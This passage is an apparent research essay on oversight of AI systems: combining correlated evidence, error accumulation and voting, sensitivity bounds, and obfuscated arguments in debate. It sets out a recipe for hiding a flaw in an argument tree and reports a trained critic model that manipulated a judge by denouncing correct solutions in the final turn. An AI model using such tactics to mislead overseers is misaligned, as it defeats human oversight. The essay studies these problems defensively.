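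This changes what the developer should believe. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 50%, and a study always clears a model that isn't scheming. One favourable study lowers the chance to 17%. Ten favourable studies lower it to about one in ten million if they are independent, but only to 9% if they share the assumption. In that case, the last nine studies together lower the chance by less than the first one did.

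The table also shows why the combination rule can't be a simple formula. A judge looking at each study separately would give the same ten answers in both cases, 20% each, but the right answers about the whole are very different. No rule that uses only those ten percentages can be correct both times, because the chance that all ten studies mislead could be anything from zero to 20%.

### Why existing methods do not combine such evidence

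Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could make an overall safety assessment catastrophically wrong even if no individual piece of evidence is. In their example, ten papers all rely on the persona selection model, a theory about how AI systems behave. They say such links arise because copies of one AI model share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Automation would probably make this worse, since copies of the same model may write most of the papers and there may be far more papers to combine.

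Some links between papers are easy to spot, such as a shared technique. Others don't show up when an overseer compares papers in pairs. For example, suppose two fair coin tosses determine which of three studies mislead. Study A misleads if the first coin lands heads, study B if the second does, and study C if the two coins match. Any two studies are independent, but all three mislead whenever both coins land heads, which happens a quarter of the time. If all three were independent, they would all mislead only an eighth of the time.

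The links can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to, all of those papers fail together, and anyone who assessed them as independent will have been overconfident.

Bowkis and colleagues say that most existing oversight methods have a straightforward way to recombine the parts. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and the researchers conclude that existing methods are not suitable for it.

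Barnes and Christiano had already proposed a partial solution. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true, and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false, but not which. If she judges them separately and gives each a 50% chance of being true, the judge may conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true. Barnes and Christiano's rule therefore has the debaters answer each question assuming the earlier answers are correct. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance and, assuming A is true, give B a 0% chance.

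The same rule gives the right result for the ten studies. The first study has a 20% chance of missing the scheming. If it does, the second has a 56% chance of missing it too. The chance rises to 91% for the third and 99% for the fourth, each time assuming that all the earlier studies missed it. Multiplying all ten figures gives the correct 10%. But the debater can supply these figures only if she knows about the shared assumption. To answer the last question, she has to judge how one study relates to nine others, which may be harder than judging the study itself. So the objection from Bowkis and colleagues still has force, because the rule requires knowledge of the links and doesn't provide it.

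### What could be done about shared assumptions

If the overseer knows about the assumption, she can make it a separate part. The judge would estimate how likely it is to be true, then assess each study twice, once supposing the assumption is true and once supposing it is false.

Bayesian belief networks do this for larger bodies of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues mention them as a technique from research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. A network is a diagram with arrows from each assumption to the evidence that depends on it, and probabilities attached to both. A network for ten studies that share one assumption needs 21 probabilities, one for the assumption and two for each study. Without the network, giving the probability of every combination of right and wrong studies takes 1,023. The smaller set is enough only if the arrows are right, and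 an assumption that nobody has noticed won't be in the diagram.

Using less evidence would also make the links simpler. An AI agent could select the few most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the overseer would then have to trust its selection. They suggest that an agent might instead write a small number of new research outputs that capture what the whole collection establishes. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original papers from these outputs alone, and the better its predictions, the higher the first agent would score.

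People could check such a collection more easily, but the proposed score measures how well the new outputs preserve the old conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If all the original papers rely on a false assumption, outputs that share it could score very well. The method would help most if the shorter collection made the assumption easier for reviewers to notice.

Bowkis and colleagues also want researchers to develop new oversight methods for linked evidence and test them on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would use the method, and the experts' answers would show whether it had helped. They propose testing whether AI agents can combine linked evidence at all by having the agents predict sets of related events whose outcomes are known. In another exercise, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team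 would try to find them with help from AI agents. These are proposals, and none of them yet gives overseers a tested way to combine such evidence.

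## How many wrong parts the whole can bear

A long piece of work will probably contain some mistakes, and checkers will miss some of them. A single mistake can make a claim false if the claim needs all of its parts to be right, but a claim that needs only a majority of them may still be true despite dozens of mistakes.

### Chains in which every part must be right

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step comes out right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent. The chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Raising that chance to 90% requires an error rate of about one in 950 steps. For a job with a million steps, the same 90% chance requires an error rate near one in ten million.

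EleutherAI, a research group, tested this early on with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The model had to evaluate nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, either directly or by simplifying them step by step from the inside out.

| Levels of nesting | Right answers, step by step | Right answers, in one go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as depth increased. If each level had succeeded independently 66% of the time, the model would have scored 44% at two levels and 29% at three. Its actual scores were lower, and EleutherAI suspected that the steps became harder as the expressions grew. The model also made more mistakes with the brackets. At three levels, 46% of its answers had the wrong number of steps or a step that made no sense, compared with 4.5% at one level.

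Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives only a rough estimate of how often the whole job succeeds. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) explains that the true rate is lower when passing work from one step to the next creates new errors, and higher when errors cluster in the same difficult cases. For example, suppose nine jobs in ten never go wrong, and in the tenth each step fails 10% of the time. The average error rate is 1% per step, so multiplying gives a 37% success rate for 100-step jobs, but about 90% of them succeed.

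Random errors may explain most of the decline on mechanical tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit procedure to follow and found that their accuracy fell with task length roughly as it would if small random errors accumulated.

### What random spot checks find

An overseer who has time to check only 50 of 1,000 parts might choose the 50 at random. If one part is flawed, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If 50 parts are flawed, she has an over 92% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume she recognises every flaw she looks at. If she recognises only half, they fall to 2.5% and about 72%.

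Fifty clean checks are good evidence that fewer than 6% of the 1,000 parts are flawed, because if 60 were flawed, she would have missed all of them less than 5% of the time. Dozens of flaws could still remain, but this doesn't matter if the claim needs only a majority of the parts to be true and the system marks 700 as true. If the claim needs all 1,000, the clean checks are weak evidence for it. In the school meals report, checking 50 random lines of the several thousand lines of code would probably miss the averaging loop that stops a month early.

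Spot checks work well when the whole can be wrong only if many parts are wrong. If one wrong part is enough to make the whole wrong, the overseer has to check every part, find out where the flaw is likely to be, or make the parts much more reliable.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made the parts more reliable by voting on each one. Their task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

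Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call gave the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy with two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model then returned its move and the new position, which went to the next call.

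For every step, the researchers collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, and the votes are independent. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The next table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 steps. It gives the chance that every one of them comes out right.

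| Chance that a single vote is wrong | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | about 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 10% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Even with a 10% error rate, a lead of eight votes would give a 98% chance of success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer jobs don't need many more votes per step.

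The system solved the puzzle without an error. One step needed 18 votes because several answers mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. The first two votes had both been wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce, and discarding the long and badly formatted answers also reduced that number.

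These steps were unusually easy to answer and check. Someone had supplied the strategy, and the current position and last move contained everything else the model needed. Each step had exactly one right answer, so a program could count votes by exact match. The researchers also knew the answers in advance, which let them measure the error rate on a sample and choose the lead before the full run. Few of these conditions hold when the question is whether a published study supports a statistical model.

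Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether they can think of one. In a preliminary experiment, the model chose how to split the work, with votes on both the splits and the answers. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. This is some evidence that voting can also help with choosing a split, though multiplication, like the puzzle, has exact answers and a well-known method.

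### When the voters make the same mistake

Voting corrects a step only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed how much this matters in *LEAD*, using Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They used the same approach of one call per move, with the strategy supplied and a three-vote lead required to accept a move. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces on each side, which takes 168 moves, the success rate with voting was only 16%.

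The jobs were thousands of times shorter than the million-step run, but their errors were distributed differently. In Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step that Pushkin and Abbé measured. In Checkers Jumping it was close to zero on most steps and above 50% on a few. If the model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, more votes make the result worse: by the formula, the right answer's chance of winning falls from 23% with a lead of three to 2% with a lead of ten.

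Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to give each step more context. When the first votes disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead, which sometimes revealed that an early move led to trouble. The method also used predictions that began one step earlier. It solved the 12-piece puzzle 56% of the time and the 13-piece puzzle 76%. But it looks ahead only after a disagreement, so it can't help when the first votes all agree on a wrong move.

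Another option is to ask different models. Pushkin and Abbé found that models from different families mostly struggled with different steps, so a mixed panel might have done better. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models and found that their errors often overlapped. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

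*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger overlap. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not reliably identify which one. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since identifying the best model requires an answer key.

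Adding voters doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula in which N votes, with a correlation of c between any two, are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 votes are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than five.

The same paper explains that the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over many answers. An overseer who asks whether a part is true or false loses this advantage, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Where possible, she may do better to have several checkers work out the answer themselves and then compare their answer with the system's. Even then, Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever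 they would have given the same one.

Adding a separate check for each part, as *Maestro Order* recommends, can also help. A check that accepts right answers six times as often as wrong ones multiplies by six the odds that an accepted answer is right. Passing two such checks would raise an answer's chance of being right from 55% to 98%. These figures come from a model that assumes the checks make independent mistakes, so they have the same weakness as voting.

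### Measuring how sensitive the whole is

Voting and extra checks reduce the number of wrong parts, but the overseer also needs to know how much harm the remaining ones can do. The sensitivity, ρ, measures how easily a few wrong parts can flip the overall result.

One way to understand the sensitivity is to imagine an opponent who has to make the whole come out wrong every time. He can corrupt different parts each time, and he wants every part to be wrong as rarely as possible. If a claim needs all five of its parts, he can corrupt one at random, so each part is wrong one time in five and the sensitivity is 5. If the claim needs a majority and all five parts are true, he has to corrupt three each time, so each part is wrong three times in five on average and the sensitivity is 5/3.

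Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a split as ρ-stable if the whole is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related. In practice, a split counts as stable if ρ is small.

Here are the values for a claim with five parts.

| Combination rule | Parts claimed true | Wrong parts needed to flip the whole | ρ | Chance that the whole is wrong if each part is wrong 1% of the time |
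|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 5 | 1 | 5 | at most 5% |
| Most must be true | 5 | 3 | 5/3 | at most 1.7% |
| Most must be true | 4 | 2 | 2 | at most 2% |
| Most must be true | 3 | 1 | 3 | at most 3% |

The first and last rows both describe claims that a single wrong part can overturn. Their sensitivities differ because only three of the parts in the last row can do this. The other two are already false, so a mistake about either of them would only add support.

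The limits in the last column hold even if the parts share an assumption and fail together, so they are very conservative when errors are independent. In that case, a whole that needs a majority of its five parts to be true fails only about 0.001% of the time, far below the limit of 1.7%.

An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper defined stability by the conditional probability that a part is true given the answers to others, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the overall probability that each part is wrong.

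### The linear program

Li and colleagues define the same quantity, called fractional block sensitivity, for any combination rule and any set of answers. Their definition starts from every group of parts whose answers would change the result if they were all changed together. We can call these flipping groups. For example, when four of five parts are true and the claim needs a majority of them to be true, any two of the true parts form a flipping group.

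The definition gives each flipping group B a weight w_B and solves a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear limits:

maximise the sum of all w_B, where no w_B is negative and, for each part, the weights of the groups containing it add up to at most 1.

The largest possible sum is ρ. In the example, the four true parts form six pairs. If each pair gets a weight of 1/3, the weights add up to 2. Each part belongs to three of the pairs, so the weights of its pairs add up to 1, which is the limit.

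Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same best value. Here the dual puts a weight tᵢ on each part i:

minimise the sum of all tᵢ, where no tᵢ is negative and the weights of the parts in every flipping group add up to at least 1.

Weights of 1/2 on each of the four true parts meet this condition and also add up to 2. The first problem shows that ρ is at least 2 and the second shows that it is at most 2.

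The overseer can also use the dual to choose one part to check at random, picking each part with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If wrong answers make the whole wrong, they form a flipping group, so their weights add up to at least 1. The part checked therefore has a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

If the agent claims all six leaves of the school meals tree are true, the best weights are 1 for leaves 1, 2a and 2b and 1/2 for each of the three studies, which makes ρ 4.5. The overseer should check each of the first three leaves 22% of the time and each study 11% of the time. If the conclusion is wrong because of wrong leaves, one check finds a wrong leaf at least 22% of the time. Choosing evenly among the six leaves would find a single wrong leaf, such as 2b, 17% of the time. The calculation assumes the split is valid, so it gives no protection against a missing leaf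 about searching through subgroups.

Sensitivity can build up over several levels, so a low ρ at each split is not enough to make a deep tree stable. A claim that two consecutive halves of a proof are both correct has a ρ of only 2. But after ten levels of halving, the tree has 1,024 steps, all of which must be right, so the whole tree has a ρ of 1,024.

### Asking for support to spare

Both Li and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a large body of research as an example. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of published papers support it, and an AI system says that two thirds do. At least a sixth of all the papers would have to switch from supporting the claim to not supporting it to overturn the result. That is a quarter of the supporting papers, so ρ is 4.

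Li and colleagues contrast this with a system that counts 50 of 99 papers as supporting the claim. One wrong paper among the 50 would overturn the result, and ρ is 50.

| Supporting papers out of 99 | ρ | Chance that ten random checks find a wrong one, if the claim is false | Chance that the claim is false if each paper is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | about 4 | at least 96% | at most 4% |
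| 50 | 50 | at least 20% | at most 50% |

The overseer can work out ρ before she checks any papers, because it depends only on the rule and the system's own answers. She can rely on a few random checks if ρ is low, but should check every supporting paper or ask for a better argument if it is high.

She could ask the system to find more evidence or to make a weaker claim. If she only needs a third of the 50 papers to support the assumption, eighteen of them would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, which lowers ρ from 50 to about 2.8. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for enough tests that the code probably behaves as intended even if no single test is convincing.

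Extra support helps only if it is reasonably good. Raising the number of true parts from three of five to all five lowers the sensitivity ρ from 3 to 5/3. But if the extra evidence is weaker and raises the limit on each part's error rate from 1% to 2%, the limit for the whole rises from 3% to 3.3%. An overseer who rewards only low sensitivity would therefore encourage the system to pad its argument with weak evidence.

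Debate rules can build in a limit on ρ, so that a debater who relies on a more sensitive argument loses.

### Arguments that need every step

Many correct arguments would fail if any single step were wrong. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps, for example, has a sensitivity of 1,000. A limit on ρ can therefore exclude correct arguments. Li and colleagues reply that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence when each piece requires an imprecise human judgement.

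This reply is convincing for the 50 papers but not for a proof that software can check. The overall error rate is at most ρ × ε, so a high ρ does little harm when ε is tiny. The Towers of Hanoi solution had a sensitivity of more than a million, but it still worked because, by the voting formula, a lead of three turns an error rate of one in 1,000 into about one in a billion. With 100 necessary steps and a 5% error rate on each, ρ × ε is 5, so the bound guarantees nothing. The overseer should therefore consider ρ together with the reliability of her checks, since a fixed limit on ρ is too crude when some checks are nearly perfect.

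The measure also doesn't reflect some useful kinds of support. Suppose a claim has two separate proofs of 500 steps each, and either would be enough. Two proofs seem much safer than one, but ρ is 500 either way, because in the worst case every error in one proof comes with an error in the other. If each proof has a 10% chance of containing an error and the errors are independent, the chance that both proofs are wrong is only 1%. An overseer with good reason to believe the errors are independent can be much more confident in the claim than ρ alone would justify.

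Safety assessments often need every part to be right, for reasons the overseer can't change. If a model could cause serious harm in any of five ways, the developer has to rule out all five. But the developer can gather more evidence about each one, for example by relying on the majority of three studies instead of a single study. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, this lowers the chance of missing a danger from about 5% to 0.15%. If the errors can be correlated in any way, the worst-case chance rises from 5% to 7.5%, because there are more studies that could be wrong.

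## Splits that hide the flaw

In most of the examples so far, mistakes got into the tree by accident. But in a debate, the side under examination chooses the split, and it can choose one that makes a flaw hard to find. The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example did this by cutting the range of possible factors in two. In 2020, people arguing about physics problems found they could do much the same without cryptography.

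### Debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and their collaborators wanted to see whether the 2018 debate proposal would work with human players. Two people who knew a good deal of physics debated a problem, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge was an online worker who knew much less physics. A fourth person, who didn't see the debate, explained what the question meant if a debater asked, so that the debaters wouldn't spend time arguing about its wording. One problem was about what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. Others involved a circular train track and a ball on a string.

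This was closer to playtesting than to a controlled experiment. According to its earlier progress report, *Writeup*, the team tried several subject areas and pools of judges before settling on quick trials, mostly among its own members. When a dishonest player found a tactic that worked, the team changed the rules.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Giving vague answers and steering away from the weak point | Each side lists its claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim at a time |
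| Making true claims that suggest something false | The debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what a word means between rounds | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of the debater's score |
| Exaggerating how certain a claim is | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

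The rule about copies came from the iceberg problem, where one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice with the air bubble inside it and sometimes only the ice. The difference matters because the water a floating iceberg displaces depends on everything below the surface, including the bubble, while the water it melts into depends only on the ice. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team first let them change earlier moves if a clarification surprised them. Later, a teammate who had read only up to the disputed statement had to answer in the debater's place.

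The scoring rule relies on debaters knowing things the judge doesn't. If it deducts one point for each choice and awards ten for exposing a flaw, a debater who knows where the flaw is can use four choices to steer the debate there and still finish six points ahead. A debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

The scoring rule discourages small exaggerations. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, but her opponent says 99.99%. If the judge picks the better answer once the truth is known, the opponent wins 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, the opponent scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so he does worse on average.

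### A recipe for hiding a flaw

One tactic still worked after all these changes. The dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the false step. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best move in a debate might be too hard for a real debater to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation in ordinary language and, as far as they could tell, for every physics question they were studying.

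Their recipe works like this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim would support your answer if it were true, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
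5. Defend both of those claims in the same way, and keep going.

In the school meals debate, Alice might claim that attendance rose most at the schools where most pupils ate the meals. This is likely if the programme worked, and could easily be true or false if it didn't. She then argues that this pattern shows the programme raised attendance. Bob is sure her conclusion is wrong, because in his experience programmes like this never have such a large effect. But he can't tell from that experience whether the pattern is absent or has some other explanation.

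Bob has to guess what to attack because the sub-claim is 50% likely. If it were only 5% likely, he would attack it, and if it were 95% likely, he would attack the step from the sub-claim to the conclusion. He has to guess again at every level, while Alice collects more assumptions. If her answer is wrong, about half of her sub-claims are false, and with enough false assumptions she can defend almost anything.

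### A tree with one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where the flaw can be traced exactly. Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each with a 50% chance of being true as far as anyone knows. An arrow means "if … then", and such a statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

```
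F  (false)                            [all must be true]
├─ 1  A                               [all must be true]
│     ├─ 1.1  B ⇒ A
│     └─ 1.2  (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
└─ 2  A ⇒ F                           [all must be true]
      ├─ 2.1  C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
      └─ 2.2  (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
```

Every split in this tree is valid. If A is true and A implies F, then F is true, and the same reasoning applies one level down. An overseer who checks only whether the splits are valid will therefore find nothing wrong. Since F is false, at least one leaf must be false, and exactly one is.

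| A | B | C | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

Each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. Alice can keep adding levels for as long as she likes. Each new level doubles the number of leaves, and still only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, each with about a 0.1% chance of being false. If Bob guesses at every split, he reaches the false leaf on average once in 1,024 debates. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so questioning her won't reveal it.

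The physics trees had the same shape. In one, the dishonest answer was "It speeds up", which was supposed to follow from "yes" answers to two sub-questions. Nobody could tell at the early branches which half contained the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it was to look at every node. A reader of the post noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

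### What the judge sees

The judge sees one side defend a long argument while the other insists that it contains a flaw but can't say where. This happens when the argument is obfuscated, but it can also happen when the argument is sound, because a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint.

| | Obfuscated argument for a wrong answer | Long, honest argument for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Says a flaw is very unlikely | Says a flaw is very unlikely |
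| Opponent | Says there is a flaw but cannot find it | Says there is a flaw but cannot find it |
| Steps the judge inspects | Almost always correct | Always correct |

Inspecting a few steps hardly helps. If the judge starts out undecided, checks 50 of the 1,024 leaves and finds them all correct, her confidence in the argument rises only from 50% to 51%. Checking every leaf would show whether the argument is sound if she never made mistakes, but with a 1% error rate she would wrongly reject about ten leaves of a sound tree.

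The judge can't solve the problem by always favouring one side. If she accepts every argument in which nobody can show a flaw, the debate loses soundness, because obfuscated arguments win. If she believes every opponent who says there must be a flaw somewhere, the debate loses completeness, because anyone can defeat a long honest argument. The payment rule doesn't help either. An honest debater who spends points to search an obfuscated argument usually ends up at a true leaf and loses them, and so does a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument.

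Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments can show the same signs. Like a dishonest argument, an honest one may not reflect how the debater reached the answer, because she has to replace her shortcuts and intuitions with steps the judge can follow. Many of the honest arguments were also long and depended on every step, as obfuscated arguments do. One honest argument tree about icebergs had more than 20 nodes, with only one branch worked out to a leaf. To repair one weak node, the debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

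The logarithmic score also means that the honest debater needs an extremely confident judge, often one who is at least 99% sure about a leaf, as the honest physics trees showed. If the honest debater gives a true leaf a 99.9% chance and her opponent gives it 96%, she scores higher only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure. A judge who is 97% sure the leaf is true would still side with the opponent. The opponent needs only this small doubt about each leaf, because if each of 30 necessary steps has an independent 96% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being sound.

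### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if someone searching it at random could find a flaw if the argument were wrong. An argument meets this condition if it is so small that the search would find even a single flaw, or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong. The claim supported by 66 of 99 papers was robust, but Alice's tree is neither small nor robust.

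The more computing power goes into training, the larger the argument can be. If training included 100,000 debates over trees like Alice's, random search would still expose about 100 false leaves, and a large enough penalty could outweigh the tactic's gains. If each tree had a trillion leaves, the search would probably expose none. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small enough or robust enough.

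Barnes and Christiano also express the limit in terms of complexity classes. Cross-examination, the rule about questioning copies, extended the 2018 PSPACE result to a larger class called NEXP. Roughly speaking, debate could then verify a proof too long to write down, if a person could understand each step. But both results need debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano think that with realistic debaters, the overseer can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA.

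The letters in MA stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is brilliant but untrustworthy, and he has to write out a complete proof. Arthur has limited time and can use random numbers to decide what to check, as in Freivalds' test of a matrix product. This only works if the proof is short enough to write down. If it is, the debaters may not need an elaborate debate. They could each write out their full argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

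One reader suggested a similar setup in which each debater writes a detailed argument in advance and then quotes passages from the other's. The reply was that debates would probably run roughly this way in practice, but this doesn't get around the limit on length.

### Whether the symmetry holds in practice

The evidence that people can do this reliably is thin. Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged from reading them that someone with practice could get good at it. She didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. The team also hadn't systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. The honest debaters may have argued badly. If they had used several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain, a single doubtful step would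 have mattered less.

The judge may also be able to learn which kinds of argument are easy to search, which would save the honest side in the RSA-2048 debate. Barnes said she might be suspicious of a roundabout argument in mechanics, because she knows energy arguments are usually simpler. But in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

One reader proposed that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. She might only be able to say that she has solved many physics problems and that this approach feels messy, which a judge without her experience could not check.

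A track record might persuade the judge where a feeling wouldn't. Researchers could plant flaws in sound arguments from a particular field and record how often debaters find them. If a new argument has a 50% chance of being flawed and debaters find 90% of planted flaws, their failure to find one in it lowers that chance to 9%. If they find only 1%, the chance hardly changes. These estimates would be too optimistic if planted flaws are easier to find than flaws an opponent has hidden. A dishonest debater would also have a reason to choose kinds of argument with no track record.

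Obfuscation can also be unintentional. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. Barnes described how the model might defend that rule in a debate by claiming one success rate for the first half of the training data and another for the second. The opponent should challenge whichever figure is wrong, but neither debater remembers the training data in enough detail to tell which one that is. Barnes thought debate would need another method alongside it for this kind of knowledge. This seems a more serious worry than the physics puzzles, because much of a model's knowledge may come from patterns like this.

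### The problem in a safety case

A debate-trained system could be dangerous if its developer wrongly assumed that the debates had exposed its false claims. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) therefore make the absence of obfuscated arguments a key assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside the company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, does research that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. They focus mainly on the danger that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. To prevent this, the developer uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and continues the training while the agent is in use.

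Since nobody can check all of the agent's answers directly, the safety case compares debate with an imaginary process called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument as a tree and asks a simulated human judge about every path through it. M would take far too much computation to run, but Buhl and colleagues expect its answers would be mostly right. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers by following a single path. Obfuscated arguments are the main way this can fail, because M visits every leaf and would find the false one, while the debaters would probably miss it.

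The developer would therefore need a mathematical proof that the debate rules and M give nearly the same answers. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed with this problem in mind. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic about it but still list avoiding obfuscated arguments as an open problem. These rules also require that small errors about the parts don't change the answer to the whole, and the safety case diagram leaves the box for evidence of this empty. The rules don't include cross-examination either, so a debater could again use "the iceberg" in two different senses. Buhl and colleagues hope that later rules can combine the two protections.

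The sketch also requires the finished paper to pass several separate debates. This helps if each debate has a reasonable chance of finding a flaw. But if the chance is one in 1,024, as in Alice's tree, 20 debates would find it only about 2% of the time. The safety case can tolerate a few such failures because it covers only uses where a small number of bad actions can't cause serious harm. Even so, Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also lists obfuscated arguments among debate's unsolved problems.

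### Experiments with language models

Buhl and colleagues ask whether obfuscated arguments will emerge as the theory predicts. No experiment published by early October 2026 seems to have tested this directly with language models, although several have trained or tested models in debates.

In the closest attempt, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. One model split a claim into parts and the other estimated how likely each part was to be true. Neither model learned much. With the smallest models, the estimates were right about 60% of the time throughout training, and the model that split the claims hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from a larger model, the parts had little to do with the original claim.

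Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say that small scale doesn't fully explain it. That is hard to establish from models that barely learned the task, and they list small models and shallow trees among their limitations. They also built no test set with hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation, so their results don't show whether a more capable model would hide flaws in this way.

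Other training experiments have produced different kinds of dishonesty. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, published in July 2026, one model proposed a solution to a competition maths problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

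These critics used the opposite tactic to an obfuscated argument. They persuaded the judge that a sound argument contained a flaw, though they couldn't show one. This supports half of what Barnes and Christiano feared by showing that a judge who gives too much weight to unsupported objections can also be exploited. The experiment doesn't test the other half, because the debates were short and never moved into sub-claims, where the proposer could have hidden a flaw.

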